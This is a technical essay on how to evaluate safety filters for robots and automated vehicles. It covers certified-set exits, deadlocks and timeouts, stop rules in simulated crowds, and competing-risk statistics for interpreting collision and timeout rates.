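Exits from the certified set need their own column in a results table, because they usually don't end a run. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, included such a column in a comparison of eleven filters. They took ten driving policies from an early stage of training, when they still drove fast and collided often. They tested each filter in 60 runs of one simulated minute each, combining the ten policies with two maps and three random seeds. The maps come from a real roundabout, with 16 vehicles, and a real intersection, with 12. Every vehicle starts in a state from which it can still avoid a collision.

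Five of the filters look only one step ahead. They use a safety margin h, which is roughly the distance to another vehicle or a lane edge minus a small required clearance, and limit how fast it may shrink:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now)

Suppose λ is 0.2 and the cart approaches its wall at 10 m/s, covering 1 m per step. The condition allows the margin to shrink by 20% per step, so the cart may hold its speed until it is 5 m from the wall, but it needs 10 m to stop. One step later, at 4 m, even full braking violates the condition, so the optimisation problem has no solution, and the cart will hit the wall at about 7.7 m/s.

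The filter that Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee propose, the backup-horizon control barrier function (BH-CBF), applies the same kind of limit to a different quantity. At each step it predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked fully, while steering along the centre of its lane, until all of them stood still. The smallest margin in that prediction is the backup value B. For the cart, B is the spare distance d − v²/(2a). The filter requires

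B(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(now)

If B is zero or positive, the braking manoeuvre satisfies this condition, so the filter always has a solution. The certified set contains the states that are safe now and have no negative backup value. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee prove that the filtered vehicles never leave this set once they are in it. The proof assumes that the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts and exchange their states and routes without delay.

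| Filter | How it looks ahead | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps | Vehicles reaching their goal per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| B-Frenet | One step | 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.75 |
| A-Condition | One step, exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| B-Disk | One step | 0.47 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.04 |
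| B-SAT | One step | 0.38 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| B-Dual | One step | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| B-Backup | Fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| A-Split | To standstill, each vehicle covers half of the limit | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| B-MPS (model predictive shielding) | To standstill, then accepts the action or brakes fully | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| A-Centralized | To standstill, one joint problem for all vehicles | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
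| A-Geometry | To standstill, simplified vehicle shapes | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.9 | 1.20 |
| BH-CBF | To standstill, exact shapes | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

(An agent-step is one vehicle moving for 0.1 seconds. A fallback is a switch to the braking manoeuvre.)

The collision column gives a rate that combines contacts with lane boundaries and contacts between vehicles, and it counts each contact between vehicles twice. Four of the one-step filters collided mostly at lane boundaries, while B-Dual collided mostly between vehicles. Counting each crash once would cut B-Dual's rate by more than a quarter and change the others less.

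The lane-boundary contacts count against the one-step filters because the lane edges were in the constraints, the vehicles could have avoided them, and a vehicle that leaves a narrow urban lane may hit a kerb or oncoming traffic. Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step at which the optimisation had no solution. A-Condition uses exact vehicle shapes and still collided 0.61 times per km, while A-Geometry simplifies the shapes and never collided, so rough shape approximations were not the main problem.

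In 14 of B-Backup's 60 runs, the vehicles reached a state from which the planned braking manoeuvre would no longer have kept them safe. B-Backup had no collisions, and a table of endings would still rank it equal to BH-CBF. Across B-Backup and A-Split, the backup value fell as low as −1.21 m. The required clearances are only 2 cm from a lane edge and 10 cm from another vehicle, so full braking from that state would have ended in a crash or a lane exit. The vehicles avoided a collision because they did something else that happened to work.

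The way two vehicles share a limit partly explains these exits. With B-Backup and A-Split, each vehicle keeps clear of the path the other would take if it braked, and uses at most half of the permitted loss of margin. If both depart from their braking paths at once, their combined loss can exceed the limit. BH-CBF prevents this by measuring both departures along one common direction. A-Split differs from BH-CBF only in this respect and left the certified set in 4 runs. The fixed horizon probably caused most of B-Backup's other exits.

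When Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee continued training the policies with B-Backup switched on, the vehicles left the certified set in 19 of 20 training runs, again without a collision. Each training run was more than twenty times as long as a test run, so the figure of 14 of 60 partly reflects the tests' one-minute length.

Model predictive shielding never left the certified set, but it is a switching filter, so it can intervene only by braking fully. On average, it did this to each vehicle about once every 1.5 seconds, compared with once every 30 seconds under BH-CBF. Such frequent braking reduces comfort and increases wear, but it is not a safety failure, and it barely reduced the number of vehicles that reached their goals. BH-CBF also did not necessarily intervene less often. In a later test with the same policies, it changed 13.7% of actions, mostly by small corrections, whereas model predictive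 shielding's 65.7 fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps amount to about 6.6%.

### A failure or a warning?

B-Backup's exits are failures if the developers claim a guarantee, because one exit from a valid start disproves it, just as a crash would. The exits are a warning if the claim is only that the policy and filter together avoided crashes in these tests. JARUS's definition of lost control includes situations whose outcome "highly relies on providence", which describes a vehicle that avoids a crash even though its fallback would have caused one.

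Treating every such exit as a failure is open to objection, because a system outside the certified set may still have several ways to stay safe. A designer who assumes weak brakes also draws a smaller set and will record more exits on the same drive. The comparison above has a similar problem because it measures every filter against BH-CBF's certified set. That is fair to B-Backup, which uses the same margins and braking manoeuvre. For the one-step filters, "60 of 60" shows that they rely on something other than this manoeuvre, and their collisions are stronger evidence against them than their exits.

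Measuring the depth of an exit helps to separate near misses from technicalities. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) supplies a bound for policies that learn from a filter and then drive without it. Let ν be the amount by which an action misses the barrier condition, and α the rate in that condition. If ν never exceeds some value ν̄, then a run that starts in the safe set satisfies

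h ≥ −ν̄/α

at every later step. The system may leave the set, but only to a limited depth, and it can't collide as long as that depth is smaller than the buffer between the edge of the set and actual contact. With α = 0.2 and a buffer of 10 cm, the policy could miss the condition by just under 2 cm at every step and still never touch anything. An exit of 1 cm would then be a warning with a known margin. B-Backup's −1.21 m came with no such bound.

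A drive that stays inside the certified set can still be unacceptable if the set leaves out a boundary that matters. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee replayed 115 km of recorded roundabout traffic with their filtered policies in place of the human drivers. No vehicle touched another or a lane boundary, and the vehicles stayed in the certified set at every step. But the filter does not encode right of way. The policies were more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating vehicle if it was more than 1.39 seconds away, compared with 3.89 seconds for human drivers. In one case, a vehicle already in the ring had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let the entering vehicle in.

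## What does a timeout say about safety?

A system that times out may have stood still, driven in circles or been ten steps from its goal when time ran out. Timeouts have four common causes, and two of them can occur without any filter.

The filter may block every action that would bring the system closer to its goal. Van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, simulated a 1 m wide square robot that has to pass through a series of gaps and knows its position only roughly. With a filter that enlarges every obstacle by a margin covering the largest possible position error, the robot never hit anything but also never reached the goal. On average, it got stuck where the gap was still 0.97 m wider than the robot's diagonal. Another filter, which shrinks the margin and slows the robot down in tight places, got it through without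 a collision.

In a deadlock, the filter would allow a way to the goal, but the policy never proposes it. For example, the filter would have let the cart with the defective policy reverse to its marker, but the policy only commanded forward motion.

The policy may also be unable to do the task. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027), in *TASC*, trained a service robot without a safety filter to cross a room full of simulated pedestrians. They retrained eight versions for a comparison. Six of them stand still when the room is empty, although all eight navigate normally once a pedestrian is present.

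Finally, a run may time out because the step limit is too short. In one of van Dolderen's tests, a longer minimum wait between margin changes delayed the robot's arrival from 35.0 to 43.7 seconds. With a 40-second limit, the slower run would have timed out.

A robot can also keep moving and still time out. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparative review, describes a robot in a hallway where an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passes through at twice the robot's top speed. With two of the three filters tested, the robot retreats into a side pocket whenever the obstacle approaches and makes no progress toward the goal.

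### A goal behind a round obstacle

Deadlocks can occur even when the policy is good and the filter works as intended. Suppose a robot can move in any direction across a floor. A round obstacle with a radius of 1 m has its centre 3 m from the goal. The policy commands the robot to drive straight towards the goal at 0.2 m/s for every metre of remaining distance. The robot starts 6 m from the goal, with the obstacle directly between them, so the commanded speed is initially 1.2 m/s.

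A projecting filter can use the barrier function h = s² − 1, where s is the robot's distance in metres from the centre of the obstacle. Then dh/dt = 2s × ds/dt. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition limits the robot's speed toward the centre to

(s² − 1)/(2s)

At the start, s is 3 and the limit is 1.33 m/s, so the filter does nothing. At s = 2 the limit is 0.75 m/s and the policy commands 1 m/s, so the filter slows the robot. At the edge of the obstacle, where s = 1, the limit is zero, so the robot creeps up to the edge and stays there, 4 m from the goal, until the run times out.

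The filter would let the robot drive around the obstacle, but it removes only the part of the command that points into the obstacle. When the whole command points that way, the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. Control theorists call the point where it stops an *undesired equilibrium*.

This equilibrium is unstable. If the robot is on the edge at an angle φ from the line, the policy's command has a component of 0.6 sin φ m/s along the edge, which the filter doesn't change. The robot takes about 8 seconds to slide a quarter of the way round if it starts 1° off the line, and about 16 seconds if it starts 0.01° off. A run that starts near the line can therefore time out under a short limit but succeed under a longer one.

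A different policy can make the resting place stable. Suppose the policy closes the distance along the line at a rate k₁ and corrects sideways offset at a rate k₂. Near the resting place, the obstacle deflects the robot sideways at 4k₁ times the robot's offset, while the policy pulls it back at k₂ times that offset. (The 4 is the distance to the goal divided by the obstacle's radius.) If k₂ is greater than 4k₁, the robot returns to the line. It then gets stuck from a whole region of start states, and a small push does not free it.

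### What the proofs cover

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse projecting filters with one barrier function, paired with a policy that would always reach the goal on its own. They prove that undesired equilibria can lie only on the boundary of the safe set. Their positions don't depend on α or on which barrier function describes the set, so engineers cannot remove a deadlock by changing either.

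For a single connected obstacle of finite size on a plane, Mestres and colleagues also prove that if every undesired equilibrium is either stable or a saddle (a point that attracts from some directions and repels in others), the number of them is odd, so there is at least one. Saddles outnumber stable points by one. In the example above, the policy that heads straight for the goal produces one saddle. The policy with k₂ greater than 4k₁ produces a stable point on the line and a saddle on each side of it.

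Some filtered systems never come to rest. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional example in which the system circles forever on the surface of a ball. They also show that in some systems with fewer controls than state variables, the state grows without bound from certain starting points, whatever the controller does. In a test, an unbounded run would probably end in a boundary exit.

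Having several obstacles can make the problem worse. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) shows that an equilibrium must be stable if it lies where as many boundaries meet as the system has dimensions. On a two-dimensional floor, this applies to an equilibrium in the notch between two overlapping discs. A generous safety margin can create such a notch by enlarging two separate obstacles until they overlap.

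### What training changes

In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) trained the policy and the filter's settings together. They simulated the filtered system from hundreds of start states at a time and penalised its distance from the goal, both along the way and at the end. They also required that the policy still reach the goal when no obstacle is in the way.

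With one round obstacle, the initial policy had a stable undesired equilibrium that trapped every run that started in the region around it. After training, all the sampled runs reached the goal. One equilibrium seems to remain, as the theory requires, but it is unstable. In a workspace with five elliptical obstacles, the initial policy had three stable undesired equilibria and one unstable one. After training, all the remaining ones were unstable. These experiments used a linear policy and a point that moves in any direction on a plane, so they do not show that the method works for a neural network that drives a car.

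Training removed the deadlocks without moving any obstacle, so a deadlock depends on both the policy and the filter. Counting it against the filter alone would be unfair if a slightly different policy would have driven around the obstacle.

Other work changes the constraints. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) derives conditions on the controller's parameters that rule out deadlock in teams of robots, but the resulting design margin is conservative. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026) adds constraints that require progress toward intermediate goals.

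### Is a stopped robot safe?

On one view, a timeout is a safe outcome with reduced performance. A robot at rest beside an obstacle is outside the failure set, so the filter has worked as intended. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) takes this view. Its method guarantees "local feasibility, not task completion", and deadlock is outside its scope.

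*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a rule that deliberately stops a robot arm. If the filter's model cannot confidently predict even what the fallback will do, the arm halts so that a person can step in. This makes sense for an arm beside a tower of blocks, where nothing else moves and waiting only delays the task.

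The opposing view is that stopping is itself a hazard where other people or vehicles are moving. The standard example is the "freezing robot" problem, which *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described for crowds. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Frozone* (2020) also counts a robot that oscillates indefinitely as frozen.

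*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze when cautious forecasts of where each person might go cover all the free space. Even with a perfect forecast for every person, the robot can still freeze if its planner does not model how people and robots make room for each other.

Freezing is mainly a problem of progress, so showing that it is dangerous takes a further argument. The Zoox vehicles that stopped in front of an oncoming lane are one example of dangerous freezing. In 488 runs in real crowds, Trautman, Ma and colleagues found in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their own, which had one. This result concerns the whole planner, so it does not show how much of the danger came from stopping.

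The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Stopping is a valid fallback only if the system can stay stopped without being harmed or causing harm. A robot arm beside a tower of blocks can do this, but a robot in a crowd can only if people walk around it.

### A stop rule in a crowd

Malmir and colleagues tested what happens when a robot stops in a simulated crowd. Their robot has 20 seconds to reach a goal in a 10 m by 10 m room while pedestrians walk back and forth across it. To the trained policy they added a rule that sets the forward speed to zero whenever the shortest time to collision falls below a threshold. This is a simple switching filter with stopping as its fallback. For each pedestrian,

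time to collision = gap between robot and pedestrian / speed at which the gap is closing

They ran 10,000 episodes for each crowd size and threshold. With ten pedestrians, the results were:

| Robot stops if time to collision is under | Success | Pedestrian collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 s | 79.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 s | 76.0% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 s | 68.0% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
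| 2.0 s | 52.9% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

(Most of the remaining runs ended in a collision with a wall.)

The stopping rule increased both timeouts and collisions, so it did not simply exchange performance for safety. At the 2.0-second threshold, it nearly doubled the collision rate. The effect was smaller in a thinner crowd of five pedestrians, where collisions rose from 4.5% to 5.7% and timeouts from 0.3% to 2.4%.

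The collisions rose because pedestrians walked into the stopped robot. The time to collision depends on the pedestrian's speed as well as the robot's, so it can stay below the threshold after the robot has stopped. The rule then keeps the robot stopped in the approaching person's path. Many collisions happened this way even without the rule. With ten pedestrians, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions, and the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s in 38%.

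The size of the effect depends on how the simulated pedestrians behave. They notice a robot only if it is in front of them and within 2 m, and then they steer around it but do not slow down. Real people would probably avoid a stopped robot more often, and Malmir and colleagues consider a temporary stop the safer failure among real people. Still, their experiment shows that a filter designer cannot assume stopping is safe. It also gives no reason to treat a low timeout rate as a sign of safety. The training penalised a timeout as heavily as a collision, which discouraged waiting, and the resulting policy almost never timed out but hit a pedestrian in about one run in six.

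### Failures that become timeouts

A filter's gains and losses are easier to see in a static scene. Seo and colleagues simulated a robot arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Their filter, UNISafe, uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change after an action. The filter overrides the policy if the model predicts that failure can no longer be avoided, or if the model's prediction is too uncertain. They count a run that ends without success or failure as an "incompletion", which is a timeout.

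The following filters were tested with the same policy, Dreamer, from 1,000 random start states. The four versions of UNISafe differ only in how they measure uncertainty.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Timeout | Filtered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| CQL (pessimistic training, no world model) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 2.3% |
| COMBO (pessimistic training with a world model) | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 54.8% |
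| SafeOnly (learns only from successful runs) | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 13.5% |
| LatentSafe (known failures only) | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7.2% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 50.9% |
| UNISafe, random noise only | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 38.7% |
| UNISafe, unfamiliarity of the situation | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 27.9% |
| UNISafe, standard version | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 37.7% |

The standard version of UNISafe cut failures from 41 to 20 per 100 runs. Safe successes rose by 14 and timeouts by 7, so successes account for about two thirds of the reduction in failures. The version that uses total uncertainty had slightly fewer failures, at 18, and would rank first if only failures were counted, but it completed the task less often than the unfiltered policy. Standard UNISafe and SafeOnly had nearly the same number of safe successes, so counting only those would hide SafeOnly's higher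 failure rate of 28 per 100 runs.

The share of steps that a filter overrides is a poor measure of its benefit. COMBO overrode more than half of all steps, but it did not reduce failures and only turned some successes into timeouts.

Seo and colleagues also tested two more policies and a harder setting in which the size, weight and friction of the blocks vary. Diffusion Policy learned to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, and LOMPO learned from recorded data with a penalty for uncertainty. Each cell gives the rate without a filter, then the rate with standard UNISafe.

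| Policy and setting | Safe success | Failure | Timeout | Filtered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, normal | 0.58 → 0.72 | 0.41 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.08 | 37.7% |
| Diffusion Policy, normal | 0.52 → 0.57 | 0.44 → 0.15 | 0.04 → 0.28 | 37.6% |
| LOMPO, normal | 0.36 → 0.41 | 0.63 → 0.26 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 60.3% |
| Dreamer, hard | 0.48 → 0.64 | 0.52 → 0.22 | 0.00 → 0.14 | 40.0% |
| Diffusion Policy, hard | 0.17 → 0.38 | 0.58 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.31 | 21.9% |
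| LOMPO, hard | 0.05 → 0.41 | 0.95 → 0.36 | 0.00 → 0.23 | 41.7% |

UNISafe reduced failures in all six comparisons, but how much it increased timeouts depended on the policy. With Diffusion Policy in the normal setting, failures fell by 29 per 100 runs and timeouts rose by 24. With Dreamer in the same setting, the filter overrode almost the same share of steps but caused far fewer timeouts. Dreamer may recover better after an override, but the results do not show what caused the difference.

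The other filters did worse in the hard setting. With Dreamer, SafeOnly overrode 50.7% of steps but reduced the failure rate only from 0.52 to 0.46, and LatentSafe reduced it to 0.49. Diffusion Policy failed more often with LatentSafe than with no filter, at a rate of 0.51 against 0.44 in the normal setting and 0.62 against 0.58 in the hard one.

For a static task like this, it is reasonable to count a timeout as much better than a toppled stack, but a timeout is still not a success. Timeouts can also lower the measured failure rate, because a stalled run has fewer chances to fail.

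### How to find the cause

Testers can usually identify the cause of a timeout by repeating the run with the filter off, repeating it with a longer time limit, and looking at what the filter did during the stall.

Runs without the filter show how many timeouts the policy produces by itself. With the UNISafe filter, Diffusion Policy timed out at similar rates in the normal and hard settings, 28% and 31% of runs. Without it, the rates were 4% and 25%, so the filter added 24 percentage points in the normal setting but only 6 in the hard one, where the policy often failed to finish anyway. Comparing individual runs would also help, because the filter may free some stalled runs and stall others.

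A longer time limit separates slow runs from stuck ones. In Seo and colleagues' normal setting, the average run with Dreamer grew from 61 steps without a filter to 96 with UNISafe. Some of the extra timeouts may have been runs that needed a little more time, but stuck runs also raise the average, so only a repeat with a higher limit can distinguish the two. Even then, a robot that eventually slides off an unstable equilibrium will look slow unless the log shows that it stood still first.

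For the third check, testers need the logged states and actions from every step of the stall, not just the share of filtered steps over the whole run. In van Dolderen's gap test, a filter with a partly reduced margin was active 30.6% of the time and never got the robot to its goal, while the filter that succeeded was active 36.5% of the time.

| Cause | Same run, filter off | Same run, longer limit | Log during the stall |
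|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks every useful action | Success or failure | Timeout | Overrides; the filter would also reject every other action that makes progress |
| Deadlock | Often a collision | Timeout, or success if the equilibrium is unstable | Overrides; the filter would accept a detour |
| Policy cannot do the task | Timeout or failure | Timeout | Few or no overrides |
| Limit too short | Success or timeout | Success | Steady progress, with or without overrides |

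If there are few overrides, the policy may be unable to do the task or so conservative that it never approaches the obstacle. Mestres and colleagues' result means that a projecting filter with one constraint can hold a system at rest only on the boundary of the safe set, so if the robot stands still well inside that set, the policy has stopped it. Deliberate halts, like those in Seo and colleagues' rule, need their own label in the log so that testers don't mistake them for stalls.

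Blocking and deadlock both produce a long series of overrides. To tell them apart, a tester can start from the stalled state, test the filter on actions that the policy did not propose, such as a step to the side, and continue the run from any that it accepts. If one of these runs reaches the goal, the stall was a deadlock, and a better policy or a different kind of correction could resolve it. If the filter rejects every safe route, the stall was blocking, and the filter's margin or its model of the hazard is too conservative.

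## Can one failure rate fall because runs end in another way?

Yes, because most tests record only one ending per run. A drone that leaves its geofence at step 50 can't hit a tree at step 300, so a filter that makes more drones leave the geofence can lower the collision rate without making flight near trees any safer. Stalling can also lower the collision rate in a static scene, because a stopped robot can't hit anything. *SafeStage* (2026), a safety test for robot arms, warns that a policy can achieve a low violation rate "by failing before it reaches the safety-critical part of the task".

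Medical statisticians call endings that rule each other out *competing risks*. Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2026), in *Illustrating Implications of Misaligned Causal Questions and Statistics*, discuss a historical trial of estrogen for prostate cancer. Some of the men died of heart disease and so could not die of cancer. If estrogen causes some heart deaths, it will appear to protect those men from dying of cancer.

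### Hazard and cumulative incidence

The *hazard* of an ending is the probability that a run ends that way at the next step, given that it is still going. The *cumulative incidence* is the share of all runs that have ended that way by a given step. The collision rate in a results table is a cumulative incidence, so it depends on the hazards of all the endings, not just collisions.

Suppose that at every step a run has a probability h_c of ending in a collision and h_e of ending in a boundary exit, and that it otherwise continues to the step limit T. To collide at exactly step t, the run must first survive t − 1 steps. The probability of this is (1 − h_c − h_e)^(t−1) × h_c. Adding up these probabilities for all steps from 1 to T gives

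collision rate = h_c/(h_c + h_e) × (1 − (1 − h_c − h_e)^T)

The first factor is the share of collisions among runs that end in a collision or an exit. The second is the probability that a run ends in one of these two ways. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues, 2021) uses a continuous-time version of this formula for the side effects of drugs.

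With h_c = 0.002 and T = 500, the formula gives:

| | No exits (h_e = 0) | Frequent exits (h_e = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 63% | 17% |
| Boundary exit | 0% | 83% |
| Timeout | 37% | 0.2% |
| Average length of a run | 316 steps | 83 steps |
| Collisions per 1,000 steps | 2 | 2 |

The collision risk at each step is the same in both columns, but the collision rate falls by almost three quarters because the runs are shorter. A filter could even double the risk at each step and still appear to improve safety. With h_c = 0.004 and h_e = 0.01, the collision rate is 29%, less than half of the original 63%.

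If the system stalls with the same probability of 0.01 per step instead of leaving the boundary, the collision rate is again 17%, and the other 83% of runs end in timeouts. Reaching the goal also ends a run, so a policy that finishes quickly has less time to crash.

The share of runs that end in a crash fell from 63% to 17%, which matters to anyone paying for the drones, but this does not show that the filter has become better at avoiding obstacles.

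### Stopping early to raise a score

CARLA reports that, under the old rules of its driving competition, participants learned to raise their scores by ending routes early instead of trying to finish them. The score was the percentage of the route completed times a penalty factor, which started at 1 and shrank with every infraction. A collision with a pedestrian, for example, halved the factor.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, calculated the best place to stop. If the infractions in an average kilometre multiply the penalty factor by I, a car that completes a fraction x of a route of L km can expect a score of about

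100 × x × I^(xL)

This is highest at x = −1/(L ln I). For their own driving model, I was about 0.43 and the routes averaged 10.3 km, so the best fraction was 0.115, or about 1.2 km. They tested the same model with and without an early stop:

| | Full route | Early stop |
|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 68.5% | 11.5% |
| Penalty factor | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Driving score | 0.96 | 5.10 |

The early stop made the score five times higher without any change in how the car drove. In March 2025, CARLA adopted its current penalty formula, which divides route completion by one plus the weighted number of infractions. If a full route brings k weighted infractions, spread evenly, the score after completing a fraction x of the route is 100x/(1 + kx). This increases with x for every k, so stopping early no longer raises the score on average.

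### Exits as missing data

Testers could try to correct for exits by treating them as missing data. Medical researchers do this with patients who leave a study early. They call these patients *censored*, meaning that the event had not happened when observation ended. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the risk at each point in time from the patients still under observation, then combines these risks into the probability that the event happens by a given time.

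In the worked example, the Kaplan–Meier method gives a collision rate of 63% with or without exits. This correctly estimates the share of runs that would collide if no run could exit, but not the share that actually collide. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* gives an example with five hip-replacement patients, three of whom need a second operation and two of whom die without one. The true share who have a second operation is 60%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 100%, because the method assumes that the two who died would have needed one too. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) compared estimates of side-effect risks in 17 drug trials and found that the Kaplan–Meier method overstated some of them by a factor of up to five.

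Even an estimate of how often runs would collide if none exited can be wrong. It relies on an independence assumption, that the runs that exit would otherwise have collided as often as the runs that remain. This assumption often fails in driving, because a car that slides off the road was probably also more likely to hit something.

Suppose half of a car's test runs take place on a wet road, where each step carries a 0.4% chance of a collision and a 2% chance of sliding off. On the dry road, neither ever happens. Over 500 steps, 8% of all runs end in a collision. If a barrier kept every car on the road and changed nothing else, 43% would, but the Kaplan–Meier method, with exits treated as censored runs, estimates only 11%. The estimate is too low because 91% of the wet runs have ended after 100 steps. Nearly all the remaining runs are on the dry road, and the method assumes that the cars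 that slid off would have had the same collision risk as the cars still running.

Real test results also suggest that some runs are more dangerous than others from the start. *SafeManip* (2026), a test of robot-arm policies, measures how often a policy breaks a safety rule when that rule applies. This rate was about 1.7 to 7 times as high in runs that failed at the task as in successful runs. Part of the difference may arise because breaking a rule can itself make the task fail.

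According to *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, the independence assumption can't be tested, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient who has died. But if a robot's simulated world continues beyond the boundary, testers can let the run go on and see whether it ends in a collision.

Estimating the hazard does not require this assumption. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher show in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (2025) that researchers may treat competing events as censored when estimating a hazard, because the hazard describes only those still at risk. Testers do need the assumption when they use the hazard to predict what would happen without exits.

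### More goals and more wall contacts

A filter that lets runs continue longer can look worse on collisions than one that stops them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested filters in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal past a block that is in a different place each time. The filter checks one action at a time and brakes the ball if it rejects the action.

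The planner works from a *latent*, a list of numbers that a neural network produces by compressing the camera images and the ball's position and speed. If the latent leaves out the block, a safe push and an unsafe one can look identical in it, and a cautious filter has to reject both. Mootz and colleagues compared three filters. The first reads the planner's latent, the second reads a latent from a network also trained to predict which actions are safe, and the third uses a separate network trained only on safety labels.

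The *overlap* measures how much caution a latent forces on a filter. Similar latents and actions were sorted into cells, and the overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 40 of 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe action, the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse an unsafe action only by refusing everything in its cell, so it must refuse at least these 40 safe actions to accept no unsafe action in the data. The filters in the experiment can make finer distinctions, so for them the overlap is a guide rather than a strict minimum.

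Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of unsafe actions. They also tested a reference filter that receives the block's position from the simulator.

| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goal reached | Stopped | Wall contact | Block contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Reference filter | – | 26% | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
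| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

("Stopped" means a timeout. In the maze runs, the filter with the separate network used a different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions.)

The last four columns use two different denominators. The contact rates cover all 150 runs, but the goal and stop rates cover only the 109 in which the block did not cut the ball off from the goal, so the rates in a row can't be meaningfully added together.

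The filter with the separate network is the least conservative of the three learned filters and reaches by far the most goals. It also has the most wall contacts, with nine in 150 runs compared with one or two for the filter on the planner's latent. One possible reason is that the ball keeps moving for longer and so has more chances to touch a wall. *A generalized theory of separable effects in competing event settings* describes a medical parallel, in which a blood-pressure drug may appear to cause kidney injuries partly because it keeps patients alive long enough to have them.

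Longer exposure probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the 109 runs with a reachable goal, the separate-network filter had six or seven contacts of any kind, and the filter on the planner's latent had at most one. The latent filter still got the ball to the goal in 39% of runs, so if the routes were about equally long, the ball travelled at most about two and a half times as far with the separate-network filter. But the routes completed with the latent filter may have been the shorter and easier ones.

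The reference filter is a better comparison because it stopped the ball as often as the separate-network filter and reached slightly more goals. It should therefore have had similar exposure to the walls, yet it had only four or five wall contacts. This suggests that the separate-network filter is worse at avoiding walls, although a difference of four or five runs could be due to chance.

The way Mootz and colleagues set the thresholds could have caused such a weakness. All three learned filters miss about 2% of unsafe actions overall, so a filter that misses fewer block hazards can miss more wall hazards at the same overall rate. On recorded actions, the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of the pushes that were unsafe because of the block, and the one with the separate network accepted 2.9%. If the block caused a tenth of all unsafe actions, the first filter would miss only about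 0.3% of wall hazards and the second about 2%. This explanation is less certain because the maze runs used a different classifier.

The existing logs could help settle the question. Every filter had the same starts, goals and block positions, so testers could check, for each of the nine wall contacts, whether the other filter had already stopped the ball by that step. They could also give each filter the same set of unsafe pushes toward a wall and count how many it accepts.

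### When collisions do not end the run

If runs continue after a collision, collisions no longer prevent other endings, but a high success rate can hide the collisions. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm without a safety filter to reach goals behind two pillars. The pillars have no solid body in the simulator, so the arm can pass through them and still reach its goal. The policy can't observe the pillars and must learn their positions from penalties during training.

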